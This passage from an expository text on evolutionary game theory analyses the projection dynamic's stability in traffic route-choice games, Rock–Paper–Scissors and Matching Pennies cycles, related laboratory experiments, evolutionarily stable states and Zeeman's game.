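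### Routes that share roads

A contractive game that is not strictly contractive can have many equilibria. Suppose a commute has two legs, with roads A and B on the first and C and D on the second, and the delay on each road equals the share of commuters using it. There are four routes, AC, AD, BC and BD. The population is in equilibrium whenever half of it uses each road, so every state (s, ½ − s, ½ − s, s) is an equilibrium.

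While all four routes are in use, x_AC − x_AD − x_BC + x_BD is constant, because its rate of change is F_AC − F_AD − F_BC + F_BD, in which the delays cancel. Populations that start at (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2) both have 70% of drivers on road A and 60% on road C, but the first ends at an even four-way split and the second at (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35). Each equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, but none is asymptotically stable, since a small disturbance can shift the population to a neighbouring equilibrium.

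Each solution still converges to a single equilibrium, which the theorem for potential games alone does not guarantee. Once a solution comes close to some equilibrium y, it cannot drift along the set of equilibria, because contraction prevents its distance to y from increasing. A planner gets a unique prediction of the traffic on each road, but not of which drivers combine A with C.

### No potential needed

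The squared-distance proof does not use a potential. Suppose routes 1 and 2 meet at a junction where drivers on route 2 have priority, so they delay drivers on route 1 but are not delayed by them. The cost of route 1 becomes 1 + 2x₁ + x₂/2, and the costs of the other two routes stay the same.

In a potential game, payoffs times changes in shares must add up to zero around any closed loop. When the whole population moves from route 3 to route 1, then to route 2, then back to route 3, the three legs contribute 2, −1/4 and −3/2. The total is 1/4, so the game has no potential. With the original costs, the middle leg contributes −1/2 and the total is zero.

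The contraction sum is now

−(2z₁² + ½z₁z₂ + z₂²) = −2(z₁ + z₂/8)² − (31/32)z₂²,

which is still negative for every change in shares. The game is strictly contractive, and its equilibrium, (0.6, 0.4, 0) at a cost of 2.4, is globally asymptotically stable. Once route 3 is empty, the gap closes as e^(−1.25t), a little more slowly than before.

Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that the two properties differ in this way because a potential requires exact equalities between the effects that strategies have on one another, which a small change in payoffs usually breaks. Strict contraction requires only inequalities, which still hold after small changes. M. J. Smith in 1979 and Stella Dafermos in 1980 used this condition to model drivers who delay each other unequally. In *Introduction to Projected Dynamical Systems for Traffic Network Equilibrium Problems*, Nagurney and Zhang (1998) say later research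 on variational inequalities began with Smith's statement of the traffic problem and Dafermos's recognition that it was a variational inequality.

The unequal delay can be fairly large. If the extra term in the first cost is kx₂, the game stays strictly contractive for k below 2√2, or about 2.83. At k = 2.9 the theorem no longer applies, but having everyone on route 2 is a strict equilibrium, with costs of 3.9, 3 and 4 on the three routes, so it is at least locally asymptotically stable.

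### Regular equilibria and the flow on the routes in use

Zhang and Nagurney's "monotonicity" approach relies on contraction, but many games are not contractive, either globally or near the equilibrium of interest. For these games they offer a separate local method, which they call the "regularity" approach.

An equilibrium is *regular* if every unused route is strictly worse than the routes in use, which is Wardrop's condition in its original strict form. The states that use only the equilibrium's routes form a face of the state space, which is an edge if there are two such routes and a corner if there is one. The *minimal face flow* is the projection dynamic on that face, with the other routes removed. Near the equilibrium, every route on the face is in use, so if payoffs are smooth, the flow is a smooth differential equation and standard methods apply.

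Zhang and Nagurney prove that if a regular equilibrium is Lyapunov stable or asymptotically stable under the minimal face flow, it is stable in the same sense under the full dynamic. In a population game the proof resembles the one for strict equilibria. Near a regular equilibrium, every route on the face has a payoff at least some amount d higher than every route off it. By the averaging rule, the total share off the face falls at a rate of at least d/2. If that share starts at a small value y, it reaches zero within time 2y/d, too soon for the other shares to change much. After that the off-face routes stay empty, because their payoffs are below the average, and the population follows the face flow exactly.

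The method can distinguish between equilibria. Suppose a bus replaces route 3 and runs more often when more people ride it, so its cost is 4 − 3.5x₃. Because this cost falls as ridership rises, the game is no longer contractive. It has three equilibria, all regular.

| Equilibrium | Cost to users | Cost of unused routes | Flow on the face | Under the full dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 7/3 | 4 | gap shrinks as e^(−1.5t) | locally asymptotically stable |
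| (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 and 2 | a single point | locally asymptotically stable, reached in finite time |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 5/3 | 2 | gap grows as e^(0.75t) | unstable |

The first equilibrium is as stable against small disturbances as before, because the flow on the face where commuters use only routes 1 and 2 does not involve the bus. But the population no longer reaches it from every starting point, and commuters who end up there have a travel cost nearly five times what it would be if all took the bus.

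*Stability of equilibrium points of projected dynamical systems* (Passacantando, 2005) describes the two extreme cases. At a corner, regularity alone is enough to establish stability, because no motion is possible on the face. Regularity adds nothing at an interior equilibrium, where the face is the whole state space and the face flow is the full dynamic.

Regularity fails only when an unused route ties with those in use. Suppose route 3 has a fixed cost of 7/3. The equilibrium is still (2/3, 1/3, 0), and it remains globally asymptotically stable because the game is still strictly contractive. But if everybody starts on route 3, that route never fully empties, and the gap to equilibrium eventually closes as e^(−0.42t). The flow restricted to the face where route 3 is unused has a faster rate of 1.5.

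### Computing the equilibrium by steps

The 1997 article also proposes a way to compute the equilibrium, the *Euler method*. Each step moves the state along the current payoffs and then returns it to the nearest genuine state:

x(k+1) = P(x(k) + aₖF(x(k))),

where P(v) is the state closest to v and aₖ is the size of step k. With aₖ = 1, the new state is the target of the target projection dynamic. Nagurney (2014), in *Topic 2*, a set of lecture slides, presents the method as a special case of the general scheme that Dupuis and Nagurney introduced in 1993. That scheme requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on qualify.

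A short calculation shows why both requirements help in a strictly contractive game. Moving to the nearest state never increases the distance to x*, so

|x(k+1) − x*|² ≤ |x(k) − x*|² + 2aₖ(x(k) − x*)'F(x(k)) + aₖ²|F(x(k))|².

The middle term is negative away from the equilibrium, by the same argument as in the squared-distance proof. The last term accounts for possible overshooting and becomes negligible relative to the middle one as aₖ shrinks. Because the aₖ sum to infinity, the steps do not shrink too quickly for the state to reach the equilibrium.

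If everyone starts on route 3, the method with these steps first moves the whole population to route 1. The next states are (0.75, 0.25, 0), (0.708, 0.292, 0) and (0.693, 0.307, 0). After 100 steps, x₁ is within about 0.0002 of 2/3.

Finding the nearest state amounts to solving a small traffic problem. In the second step, the method adds half the payoffs (−3, −2, −4) to (1, 0, 0), which gives (−0.5, −1, −2). The nearest state is the equilibrium of an imaginary network with three separate routes whose delays are 0.5, 1 and 2 plus their own traffic. With the first two routes in use, their common delay is (0.5 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.25. This is below the third route's delay of 2, so the third route is empty and the traffic is 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

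Nagurney (2002), in *Variational Inequalities*, describes this procedure, called exact equilibration, for any number of separate routes with linear costs. It sorts the routes by their cost when empty and adds them in that order until the common cost is below the cost of the next empty route. Nagurney and Zhang note that the Euler method splits a network into many such problems, which a computer can solve simultaneously and in closed form. The original three-route example needs only one pass, which gives a common cost of (1/2 + 2 + 1)/(1/2 + 1) = 7/3. The Euler method's steps become necessary when routes share roads or costs are not linear.

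Keeping the step size fixed at a is simpler but riskier. Once route 3 is empty, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − 1.5a. At a = 1, each step moves the state to the other side of the equilibrium and halves its distance from it. At a = 4/3, the state moves back and forth forever. Nagurney's lecture gives a sufficient condition for a fixed step to converge, which for routes 1 and 2 alone requires a to be below 1. *On the Convergence of the Method of Successive Averages for Calculating Equilibrium* shows that, in general, a broader family of route-adjustment systems eventually gets close to equilibrium with fixed steps and converges with decreasing steps.

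### Changing demand and late information

Transport researchers classify the projection dynamic as a *day-to-day* model, in which drivers adjust their routes from one day to the next. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Day-to-day Network Flow Dynamics* (2024) lists it with Smith's rule and the target projection dynamic. These models satisfy positive correlation, which for traffic means that today's route choices would take less total time than yesterday's if yesterday's travel times still applied.

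The global result assumes that the number of travellers stays fixed. Cojocaru, Daniele and Nagurney let demand vary over the day in *Projected Dynamical Systems, Evolutionary Variational Inequalities, Applications, and a Computational Procedure*. They compute the equilibrium at a series of moments, each as a rest point of the projected system for that moment, and join the results into a curve. In the three-route example with total demand D, everybody takes route 1 until D reaches ½. Routes 1 and 2 then share the traffic until D reaches 3.5, and all additional drivers take route 3. At D = ½ and D = 3.5, an unused route is exactly as good as those in use, so the equilibrium is not regular.

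The static model used here assumes that traffic at one moment does not slow traffic at the next. Models of dynamic traffic assignment instead track queues and departure times, and they require equal travel times only among drivers who leave the same place for the same destination at the same time. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, warns that such an equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique. With strictly contractive costs, the static model has a single equilibrium that attracts every population, but this result does not automatically carry over to rush-hour traffic.

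The global result also assumes that drivers respond to current costs. Suppose that drivers on routes 1 and 2 instead respond to costs that are τ units of time old. The gap then changes at a rate of −1.5 times its value τ ago. By a standard result on delay equations, it dies out only if 1.5τ is less than π/2, or τ is below about 1.05. With a longer delay, drivers keep switching to a route after it has filled up, and traffic moves back and forth between the two routes in growing swings until one of them is empty. This happens even though the roads and their equilibrium are unchanged and the game is still strictly contractive.

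Live navigation shortens this delay but creates new ones, because traffic takes time to build up on a route after drivers choose it. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) notes that real-time guidance can itself cause congestion or oscillation. It analyses parallel routes on which traffic density and route choice change at the same pace. Drivers follow a logit rule, so they are more likely to choose better routes, but some still take worse ones. For networks that start out uncongested, the paper identifies a class of traffic information, based on current densities, that guarantees a unique and asymptotically stable equilibrium and keeps every route below the density at which traffic stops flowing freely. This extends the stability question from how drivers respond to costs to what a navigation service should tell them.

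## Rock–Paper–Scissors and Matching Pennies: populations that circle the equilibrium

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a common strategy makes the strategy that beats it attractive, and once that one becomes common, the third becomes attractive in turn. Whether the population ever settles depends on the payoffs. Suppose a winner gains w, a loser loses l and ties pay nothing. The payoffs are then

F_R = w·x_S − l·x_P, F_P = w·x_R − l·x_S, F_S = w·x_P − l·x_R.

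The only Nash equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The unweighted average of the three strategies' payoffs is (w − l)/3 at every state, so the projection dynamic is linear in the interior.

Let z_R, z_P and z_S be the amounts by which the shares exceed one third. They sum to zero, and the interior rule becomes dz_R/dt = w·z_S − l·z_P, with matching equations for the other two. Because z_P + z_S = −z_R, we can split the right-hand side into two parts:

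dz_R/dt = ½(l − w)·z_R + ½(l + w)·(z_S − z_P).

The first part moves the state directly towards or away from the equilibrium, so the distance between them is proportional to e^((l − w)t/2). The second part is perpendicular to the first, and its length is ½(l + w)√3 times that distance. It therefore turns the state around the equilibrium at an angular speed of ½(l + w)√3, from Rock towards Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again.

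### Three versions of the game

Lahkar and Sandholm draw the solutions for three pairs of payoffs. The details in the table come from the formulas above and apply while every strategy is in use.

| | w = 3, l = 2 | w = l = 1 | w = 2, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one lap | 1.45 | 3.63 | 1.45 |
| Distance after one lap | × 0.48 | unchanged | × 2.07 |
| Stability of the equilibrium | globally asymptotically stable | Lyapunov stable only | unstable |

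When a win raises the payoff by more than a loss lowers it, the game is strictly contractive, and the squared-distance proof for commuters applies. If everybody starts on Rock with w = 3 and l = 2, people first switch to Paper. They start playing Scissors when Paper's share reaches 7/15, at about t = 0.34. The population then spirals inwards and is within 0.05 of the equilibrium by about t = 4.6.

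With w = l = 1, each solution that starts within 1/√6 (about 0.41) of the equilibrium stays on a circle around it forever. The circle of radius 1/√6 is the largest that fits in the triangle, and it touches each edge at its midpoint. Solutions that start farther out eventually join this circle. From (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), at distance 0.57, the population follows a wider arc until Scissors dies out at (0.78, 0.22, 0). It then moves along the edge to (½, ½, 0), where Scissors comes back into use and the population joins the largest circle. On that circle, each strategy's share swings between zero and two-thirds.

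With w = 2 and l = 3, a population that starts 0.01 away from the equilibrium takes about 7.4 units of time, or five laps, to reach an edge. A solution can reach the Rock–Paper edge only where the payoff to Scissors is below the plain average, that is, where the Paper share is below 8/15, the exit point found earlier. It therefore passes through that point. The other two edges have matching exit points, so every solution that starts away from the equilibrium ends up on the same closed orbit.

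One lap of this orbit takes 1.52 units of time, about a third of it on the edges. Each strategy's share ranges from zero to 0.71. The average payoff is between −0.25 and −0.22 on the orbit, higher than the −1/3 at the equilibrium, because people tie more often when the population is lopsided, and ties avoid the heavy losses.

### Why distance is conserved in zero-sum games

The version with w = l is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When a single population plays such a game, Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, so z'Az, and therefore the contraction sum, is zero for every change in shares z.

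In the squared-distance proof, the rate of change of the squared distance is a sum of three terms, none of them positive. If the game is zero-sum and both the equilibrium x* and the current state x are interior, all three terms are zero. The contraction term is zero, as just shown. The other two are zero because the entries of x − x* sum to zero, while all strategies have the same payoff at x* and the entries of the boundary correction are all equal at an interior state. The distance therefore stays constant as long as every strategy remains in use, for any number of strategies.

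The correction can be negative on the boundary, so solutions that start far from the equilibrium move in to the largest circle. If everybody starts on Rock with w = l = 1, Paper grows at speed ½, and the distance to the equilibrium halves from 0.82 to 0.41 in one unit of time.

### Squared speed as a second test

Lahkar and Sandholm's second test is that the speed of motion never rises in the interior of a contractive game. The proof is short. Write V for the motion and DF for the matrix of payoff derivatives. In the interior, payoffs change at the rate DF·V, and the squared speed changes at the rate

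d(V'V)/dt = 2V'DF·V.

In a contractive game with smooth payoffs, z'DF·z is at most zero for every change in shares z, so this rate is never positive. In a zero-sum game it is zero, so the speed is constant.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, the interior speed is √(w² + wl + l²) times the distance from the equilibrium, so the two tests agree in the interior. They can differ on the boundary. With w = l = 1, a population that starts entirely on Rock moves at speed 0.71 along the whole edge and keeps that speed on the circle, although its distance from the equilibrium has halved. With the same payoffs, a population that starts at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) slows from 0.99 to 0.71 when the share playing Scissors reaches zero.

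### Why other dynamics converge

Hofbauer and Sandholm compare six dynamics in contractive games. The projection and replicator dynamics can circle forever in zero-sum games, but the Smith, best response, logit and Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics converge. Under the *best response dynamic*, people reconsider at a constant rate and switch to the strategy that currently pays best. The *logit dynamic* is a noisy version in which people choose strategies with probabilities proportional to exponentials of their payoffs. Under the *BNN dynamic*, people switch to strategies that pay more than the population's average, at a rate equal to the excess.

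The table gives the rate at which squared distance from the equilibrium changes under each rule, at two states of the game with w = l = 1.

| | At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | At (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0 | 0 |
| Replicator | −0.012 | +0.012 |
| Smith | −0.048 | −0.012 |
| BNN | −0.048 | −0.048 |
| Logit, payoffs divided by 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| Best response | −0.16 | −0.36 |

Under the replicator dynamic, the population moves toward the equilibrium at one state and away from it at the other. The dynamic conserves *relative entropy*, the sum of x*ᵢ ln(x*ᵢ/xᵢ) over the strategies used at equilibrium. In this game, the product of the three shares is therefore constant, so a population that starts at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) always has a product of 0.03. Relative entropy changes at the rate (x − x*)'F(x), and squared distance under the projection dynamic changes at twice that rate in the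 interior. Both are therefore constant in exactly the same games, as Sandholm and colleagues show by plotting the two sets of orbits side by side.

The four convergent dynamics have a source of damping that the projection and replicator dynamics lack. Under the convergent dynamics, if a strategy's share is a little too large, more people leave it but no more join it, even if payoffs stay the same. Under the projection and replicator dynamics, inflow and outflow are symmetric, so only payoffs can pull the population inwards.

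This damping is not always enough to make play converge. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the example of an altered BNN rule that satisfies positive correlation but cycles forever from many starting states in the zero-sum game. Under this rule, people nearly stop switching to a strategy when the one it beats is doing well, so Rock gains few users while Scissors has a high payoff.

They attribute convergence to *integrability*, which means that the switching rates are the slopes of a single function of the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, the payoff vector points neither towards nor away from the equilibrium. Integrability ensures that, averaged over a lap, the motion deviates from the payoff vector towards the equilibrium. In the interior, the projection dynamic doesn't deviate from the payoff vector at all.

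### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two separate populations play against each other. Each person picks Heads or Tails. A member of population 1 wins 1 from the opponent if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let h be the share of population 1 that plays Heads and g the share of population 2 that does. With two strategies, each share moves at half the payoff gap, so

dh/dt = 2(g − ½), dg/dt = −2(h − ½).

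The state (h, g) moves in a square and circles the equilibrium (½, ½) once every π units of time. As in Rock–Paper–Scissors, populations that start too far out join the largest circle, which here has radius ½. If everybody starts by playing Heads, population 2 moves towards Tails until half of it has switched, at t = ½, and the state then follows that circle.

In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a larger prize for winning makes the equilibrium stable, but no such change can do so in Matching Pennies. Suppose population 1 gains 3 instead of 1 from a match on Heads. Then dh/dt = 3(g − ⅓), the equilibrium moves to (½, ⅓), and the quantity 2(h − ½)² + 3(g − ⅓)² stays constant, so the populations move along ellipses instead of circles and still never settle.

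Hofbauer and Sandholm prove more generally that when people's payoffs do not depend on their own population's mix, a game can be contractive only if its contraction sum is always zero. The proof is short for two populations whose payoffs are linear in the shares. Each term in the sum multiplies a change in one population by a change in the other, so reversing one population's change reverses the sign of the sum. A sum that is never positive therefore can never be negative either. Strict contraction thus requires people to affect the payoffs of others in their own population, as drivers on the same road do.

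### Volume and the instability of mixtures

The obstacle also arises outside contractive games. Suppose every state in a small region around an interior equilibrium moves for a time t. *Liouville's formula* gives the rate at which the region's volume changes by adding up how strongly each share's speed depends on that same share. If each population's payoffs do not depend on its own mix of strategies, its speeds under the projection dynamic do not depend on that mix in the interior either. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the volume stays constant while the region stays in the interior.

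A small region around an asymptotically stable equilibrium would have to shrink to a point, so its volume would have to fall to zero. No interior equilibrium of such a game is therefore asymptotically stable under the projection dynamic. The divided Hawk–Dove groups in the Santa Cruz experiment are an example in which the populations don't circle the equilibrium. The difference between the two groups' Hawk shares grows as e^(4.5t), while the distance of their sum from its equilibrium value shrinks as e^(−4.5t), so the region stretches in one direction exactly as fast as it narrows in the other.

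The argument extends to regular equilibria that are partly mixed. Near one of these, the population soon follows the flow on the smallest face containing the equilibrium. The equilibrium lies in the interior of that face, and the flow preserves volume there, so the equilibrium can be asymptotically stable only if the face is a single point, in which case the equilibrium is strict.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, prove the corresponding result for regularized learning, the score-based rules described earlier. In their model, volume in the space of scores stays constant for every game and every such rule. Sets of mixed strategies can still shrink, which allows strict equilibria to attract. They conclude that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable if every equilibrium is regular, which is true in almost all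 games.

The family includes the replicator dynamic and the closest-point version. The closest-point version coincides with the projection dynamic while every action is in use, so the two results agree near an interior equilibrium. Farther out they can differ, because the closest-point version also tracks scores for unused actions. In Matching Pennies with extreme enough initial scores, it passes through all four corners of the square on every lap, whereas under the projection dynamic play would join the largest circle.

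Mixed equilibria can't attract, but some sets of strategies can. A set that allows each player certain actions is *closed under better replies* if any deviation from it lowers the deviator's payoff. Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that, under regularized learning, the mixtures of the allowed actions are stable and attracting exactly when the set has this property. In Matching Pennies, the only such set contains all four combinations of actions, so the theorem doesn't narrow down where in the square play ends up.

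Learning in steps makes the instability worse. If the two populations in Matching Pennies update together in steps of size a, each step moves the state at right angles to the line to the equilibrium and multiplies its squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 4a². With a = 0.1, the state is 87% farther from the equilibrium after a lap of about 32 steps. Smaller steps reduce the growth per lap but do not eliminate it.

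The volume argument does not apply to some more elaborate rules. If people respond to current payoffs plus τ times the rate at which payoffs are changing, the distance to equilibrium in Matching Pennies shrinks at the rate 4τ/(1 + 4τ²). For τ = 0.1 this is about 0.38, and each lap cuts the distance by about 70%. The distance shrinks because the speed of each population now depends on how the other is responding to that population's mix.

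Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, study a broad class of learning rules in which players keep extra information, such as forecasts or estimates, but do not know each other's payoff functions. They prove that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every action is used, and its payoffs meet a mild condition, some rule in this class converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points.

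However, the rule has to suit the game. They construct pairs of games in which any rule that reaches the mixed equilibrium of one fails to reach that of the other. Some mixed equilibria also require a rule whose extra component is itself unstable, and such a rule is hard to regard as natural behaviour. I think this qualifies the instability result but doesn't reverse it. A designer who knows the game can stabilise a mixture, but the theorem gives little reason to expect ordinary people to do so.

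### Cycles in the laboratory

Early experiments on Rock–Paper–Scissors found little sign of cycles. Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy ran 30 sessions in which eight people played 100 simultaneous rounds, with a loss worth −1 and a win worth 0.1, 1 or 3. Under the projection dynamic, small deviations from equilibrium would grow as e^(0.45t) when a win is worth 0.1, stay the same size when it is worth 1, and shrink as e^(−t) when it is worth 3. Average play was close to the equilibrium in all three versions. The typical distance from equilibrium was about what random choice would produce when a win was worth 1 or 3, and larger when it was worth 0.1.

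That fits the theory, but the test was weak. If eight people each choose at random, the group is typically 0.29 away from the equilibrium. The largest circle has a radius of 0.41, so noise of that size can hide a cycle.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, reduced the noise by letting people choose mixtures and adjust them continuously. They ran 11 sessions at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which groups of eight played 25 three-minute periods. Participants chose a mixture by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed the current payoff of every mixture. Their payoffs depended on the group's average mixture.

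In the "slow" condition, a participant's mixture moved towards the clicked point and took ten seconds to go from one corner to another. In the "instant" condition, it jumped there at once. Two other conditions divided each period into 20 rounds of simultaneous choices, one allowing only pure strategies and the other allowing mixtures.

The experiment used a stable and an unstable game, both with unequal payoffs and an equilibrium at 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors. In the stable game, ties paid 36, wins 66 or 96, and losses 24 or 30. In the unstable game, ties paid 60, wins 66 or 72, and losses 0 or 30. A third game, also unstable, reversed the second game's cycle. For these payoffs, the projection dynamic predicts that small deviations from equilibrium shrink about twelvefold per lap in the stable game and grow about twelvefold per lap in the unstable ones.

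The groups circled the equilibrium, completing about ten laps in typical slow periods. They moved counter-clockwise in the first two games and clockwise in the reversed one, as the payoffs imply. Cason and colleagues found larger cycles in the unstable game than in the stable one under every condition. Average payoffs in the unstable games were between 48.8 and 50.7, above the equilibrium payoff of 48, because people who circle tie more often. For the same reason, the projection dynamic predicts higher payoffs than at equilibrium in the equal-payoff version with w = 2 and l = 3.

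The sizes of the cycles fit less well. In the stable game the cycles didn't die out, and groups were still about 0.1 away from the equilibrium in later periods. The projection dynamic cannot explain this if people respond to current payoffs in small steps. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps large enough to keep overshooting, and their simulations of noisy best responses show the same pattern.

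In the unstable games, the observed cycles were significantly smaller in every condition than the orbits of both the projection dynamic and the best response dynamic. The projection dynamic's orbit runs partly along the edges of the strategy triangle and has a mean squared distance from equilibrium of about 0.24 by my calculation. The best response dynamic has a smaller triangular orbit, with a mean squared distance of 0.187. Cason and colleagues conclude that noisy best responses fit better, since mistakes pull a group towards the middle of the strategy triangle. The experiment therefore supports the division into stable and unstable games, which the projection dynamic shares with the best response dynamic, but counts against the projection dynamic's orbit.

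The results were less clear in the simultaneous rounds. Cason and colleagues counted a lap whenever the group crossed a line from the equilibrium to one edge, and with the stable payoffs they found no significant direction of rotation. A later comment on the experiment reports two errors in this count and, after correcting them and scanning the whole triangle, significant cycles in all the simultaneous-round conditions too.

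## Unequal cycles and Zeeman's game: what local stability does and does not require

In symmetric Rock–Paper–Scissors, solutions wind around the equilibrium in circular spirals, so their distance from it always falls, always rises or never changes. Unequal payoffs stretch the spirals, so a population can move away from the equilibrium for part of every lap and still converge to it.

### Evolutionarily stable states

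A state x* is an evolutionarily stable state (ESS) if (y − x*)'F(y) is negative at every other nearby state y. This means that a few newcomers who use the strategies in the proportions x* would earn more on average than the residents of a population at y. Sandholm points out that comparing group averages makes little sense in a theory of individual choice, and uses the condition only as a tool for proving stability.

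Maynard Smith and Price originally defined an ESS in 1973, for animals that all play the same mixed strategy. In terms of population states, x* is an ESS if it is a Nash equilibrium and any other nearby y that does equally well against x* earns less against itself than x* earns against y. Every strict equilibrium is an ESS because no other y does equally well against x*. At an interior equilibrium every y does equally well against x*, so the second condition must hold for every other nearby y.

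The equilibrium of any strictly contractive game, such as Hawk–Dove, is an ESS. In the two-app game, let x* be the state where everyone uses the first app, and let y be the state where a share s has moved to the second. Then (y − x*)'F(y) = s(3s − 1), which is negative for 0 < s < 1/3, so x* is also an ESS. The app game is not contractive near x* or anywhere else, so an equilibrium can be an ESS even if the game is not contractive near it.

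At a *regular ESS*, no unused strategy ties with those in use, and z'DF(x*)z is negative for every non-zero change z that moves people only among the strategies in use, where DF is the matrix of payoff derivatives. Sandholm gives two-strategy examples that fall just short:

- With payoffs (1, x₁), everyone using strategy 1 is an ESS, because strategy 2 pays less as soon as anyone uses it. But the two payoffs tie at the equilibrium itself.
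- With payoffs ((x₂ − ½)³, 0), the even split is an ESS, but near it the payoff gap grows only with the cube of the deviation, so the derivative is zero.

When payoffs are linear in the shares, as in games where players are randomly matched in pairs, every ESS satisfies the derivative condition. An ESS can then be irregular only if an unused strategy earns as much as the strategies in use.

### Every ESS attracts its neighbourhood

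The squared-distance argument from the commuting games also works near an ESS. With L for the squared distance to x* and r for the boundary correction, as before,

dL/dt = 2(x − x*)'F(x) + 2(x* − x)'r.

For commuters it was enough that the last term is never positive. Near x* it is exactly zero. Every strategy in use at x* is also in use at nearby states, so x* − x has non-zero entries only for strategies in use at x. The entries of r for those strategies are all equal, and the entries of x* − x sum to zero. What remains is

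dL/dt = 2(x − x*)'F(x).

If x* is an ESS, the right side is negative at every other nearby state. The distance to x* therefore falls, so solutions that start in a small ball around x* stay there, and they converge to x* for the same reason as in a strictly contractive game. Every ESS is thus locally asymptotically stable under the projection dynamic, including those that are on the boundary or not regular. Lahkar and Sandholm state their theorem for contractive games, but near an ESS their calculation uses only the sign of this product.

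By the same formula, if x* is not an ESS, there are states arbitrarily close to it at which the distance is not falling. So x* is an ESS exactly when, under the projection dynamic, the Euclidean distance to x* falls at a positive rate at every other nearby state.

Friedman's rule, under which extinct strategies stay extinct, gives the same rate of change near x* because it also subtracts one common number from the payoffs of all strategies in use. Every ESS on the boundary is therefore stable under his rule, even if it is not regular, which settles the case Friedman left open.

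Regularity still affects the speed. At a regular ESS, the gap closes exponentially once no one plays the strategies that are unused at the ESS. In the first irregular example above, the share playing strategy 2 never reaches zero, and in the second the gap closes more slowly than exponentially.

For the replicator dynamic, relative entropy falls near any ESS, so regularity is again unnecessary. For the best response dynamic and for broad families that include the Smith and BNN dynamics, Sandholm proved in 2010 that every regular ESS is asymptotically stable. The natural Lyapunov functions for those dynamics can rise while some people still use strategies that the equilibrium excludes. Sandholm therefore added a large multiple of the share of people using those strategies, which falls fast enough to compensate because the strategies have strictly lower payoffs. Under the projection dynamic,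 distance works as a Lyapunov function without an added term. Sandholm left open whether the 2010 result extends to every ESS in games with more than two strategies.

The proof also works for several populations if the definition adds the products (y − x*)'F(y) across populations, as Peter Taylor proposed in 1979. But when people's payoffs do not depend on their own population's mix, only strict equilibria meet this definition. This agrees with the volume argument, which shows that mixed equilibria cannot be attractors in games such as Matching Pennies.

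### An eigenvalue test for interior equilibria

An interior equilibrium that is not an ESS may still be stable, and in a matrix game there is a complete test. While every strategy is in use, as Sandholm and colleagues note, the projection dynamic for payoffs Ax is linear. Let z = x − x* be the deviation from the equilibrium. Subtract from each column of A its plain average and call the result B. Then

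dz/dt = Bz.

If a deviation z is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, it is multiplied by e^(λt) after time t. A complex pair of eigenvalues a ± ib produces a spiral that turns at angular speed b and grows or shrinks as e^(at). The entries of z always sum to zero, so only the n − 1 eigenvalues for such deviations matter. The equilibrium is locally asymptotically stable exactly when all of them have negative real parts.

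With three strategies there are two relevant eigenvalues. Both have negative real parts when their sum is negative and their product is positive. Their sum equals the total of the diagonal entries of A minus a third of the total of all nine entries.

The ESS condition is that z'Az is negative for every non-zero z whose entries sum to zero. Under this condition, distance to the equilibrium falls in every direction, so no deviation can grow or keep its size. An ESS therefore always passes the test.

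Under the projection dynamic, linearization always settles the local stability of an interior equilibrium, because the interior equation is exactly linear. Under the replicator dynamic, it can be inconclusive. In a game that the mathematician Christopher Zeeman credits to Karl Sigmund and co-workers, four chemicals in a cycle each speed up the growth of the one before, so the payoffs are (x₂, x₃, x₄, x₁). The relevant eigenvalues at the even mixture are −1 and ±i under the projection dynamic, and a quarter of these under the replicator dynamic. Under the projection dynamic, if x₁ starts s above one quarter, x₃ starts s below it, and the other two shares start at one quarter, the shares oscillate around one quarter forever, with x₁ = ¼ + s·cos t. Under the replicator dynamic, higher-order terms make the even mixture attract every interior state.

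### Zeeman's game

Zeeman (1980), in *Population dynamics from game theory*, also gives a three-strategy game with a stable mixture that is not an ESS. Its payoff matrix is

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all three strategies pay 2/3, so the even mixture is a Nash equilibrium. The column averages are −4/3, 3 and 1/3. Subtracting them, and replacing z₃ by −z₁ − z₂, gives

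dz₁/dt = (17z₁ + 22z₂)/3, dz₂/dt = −(19z₁ + 23z₂)/3.

The eigenvalues solve λ² + 2λ + 3 = 0, so they are −1 ± i√2. Small deviations shrink as e^(−t) while rotating around the equilibrium once every 4.4 units of time. Under the replicator dynamic the eigenvalues are one third of these, as Zeeman reports, because near the even mixture the replicator dynamic matches the projection dynamic to first order, but at a third of the speed.

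The ESS test gives z'Az = 5z₁² − 8z₂², which is positive for some deviations. Suppose 1% of the population moves from strategy 3 to strategy 1, so z₂ = 0. Strategy 1's users gain, more people join them, and the distance to the equilibrium grows. It more than doubles by about t = 0.57, returns to its initial value at about t = 1.4, and falls to about 1% of that value after one full turn around the equilibrium.

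Zeeman explains the detour as a chain of reactions. Extra users of strategy 1 have a small advantage at first, but they also help strategy 3, which grows and removes that advantage. Strategy 2 then grows and removes strategy 3's advantage. The ESS condition compares payoffs at a single moment, so it does not account for the later loss of strategy 1's advantage.

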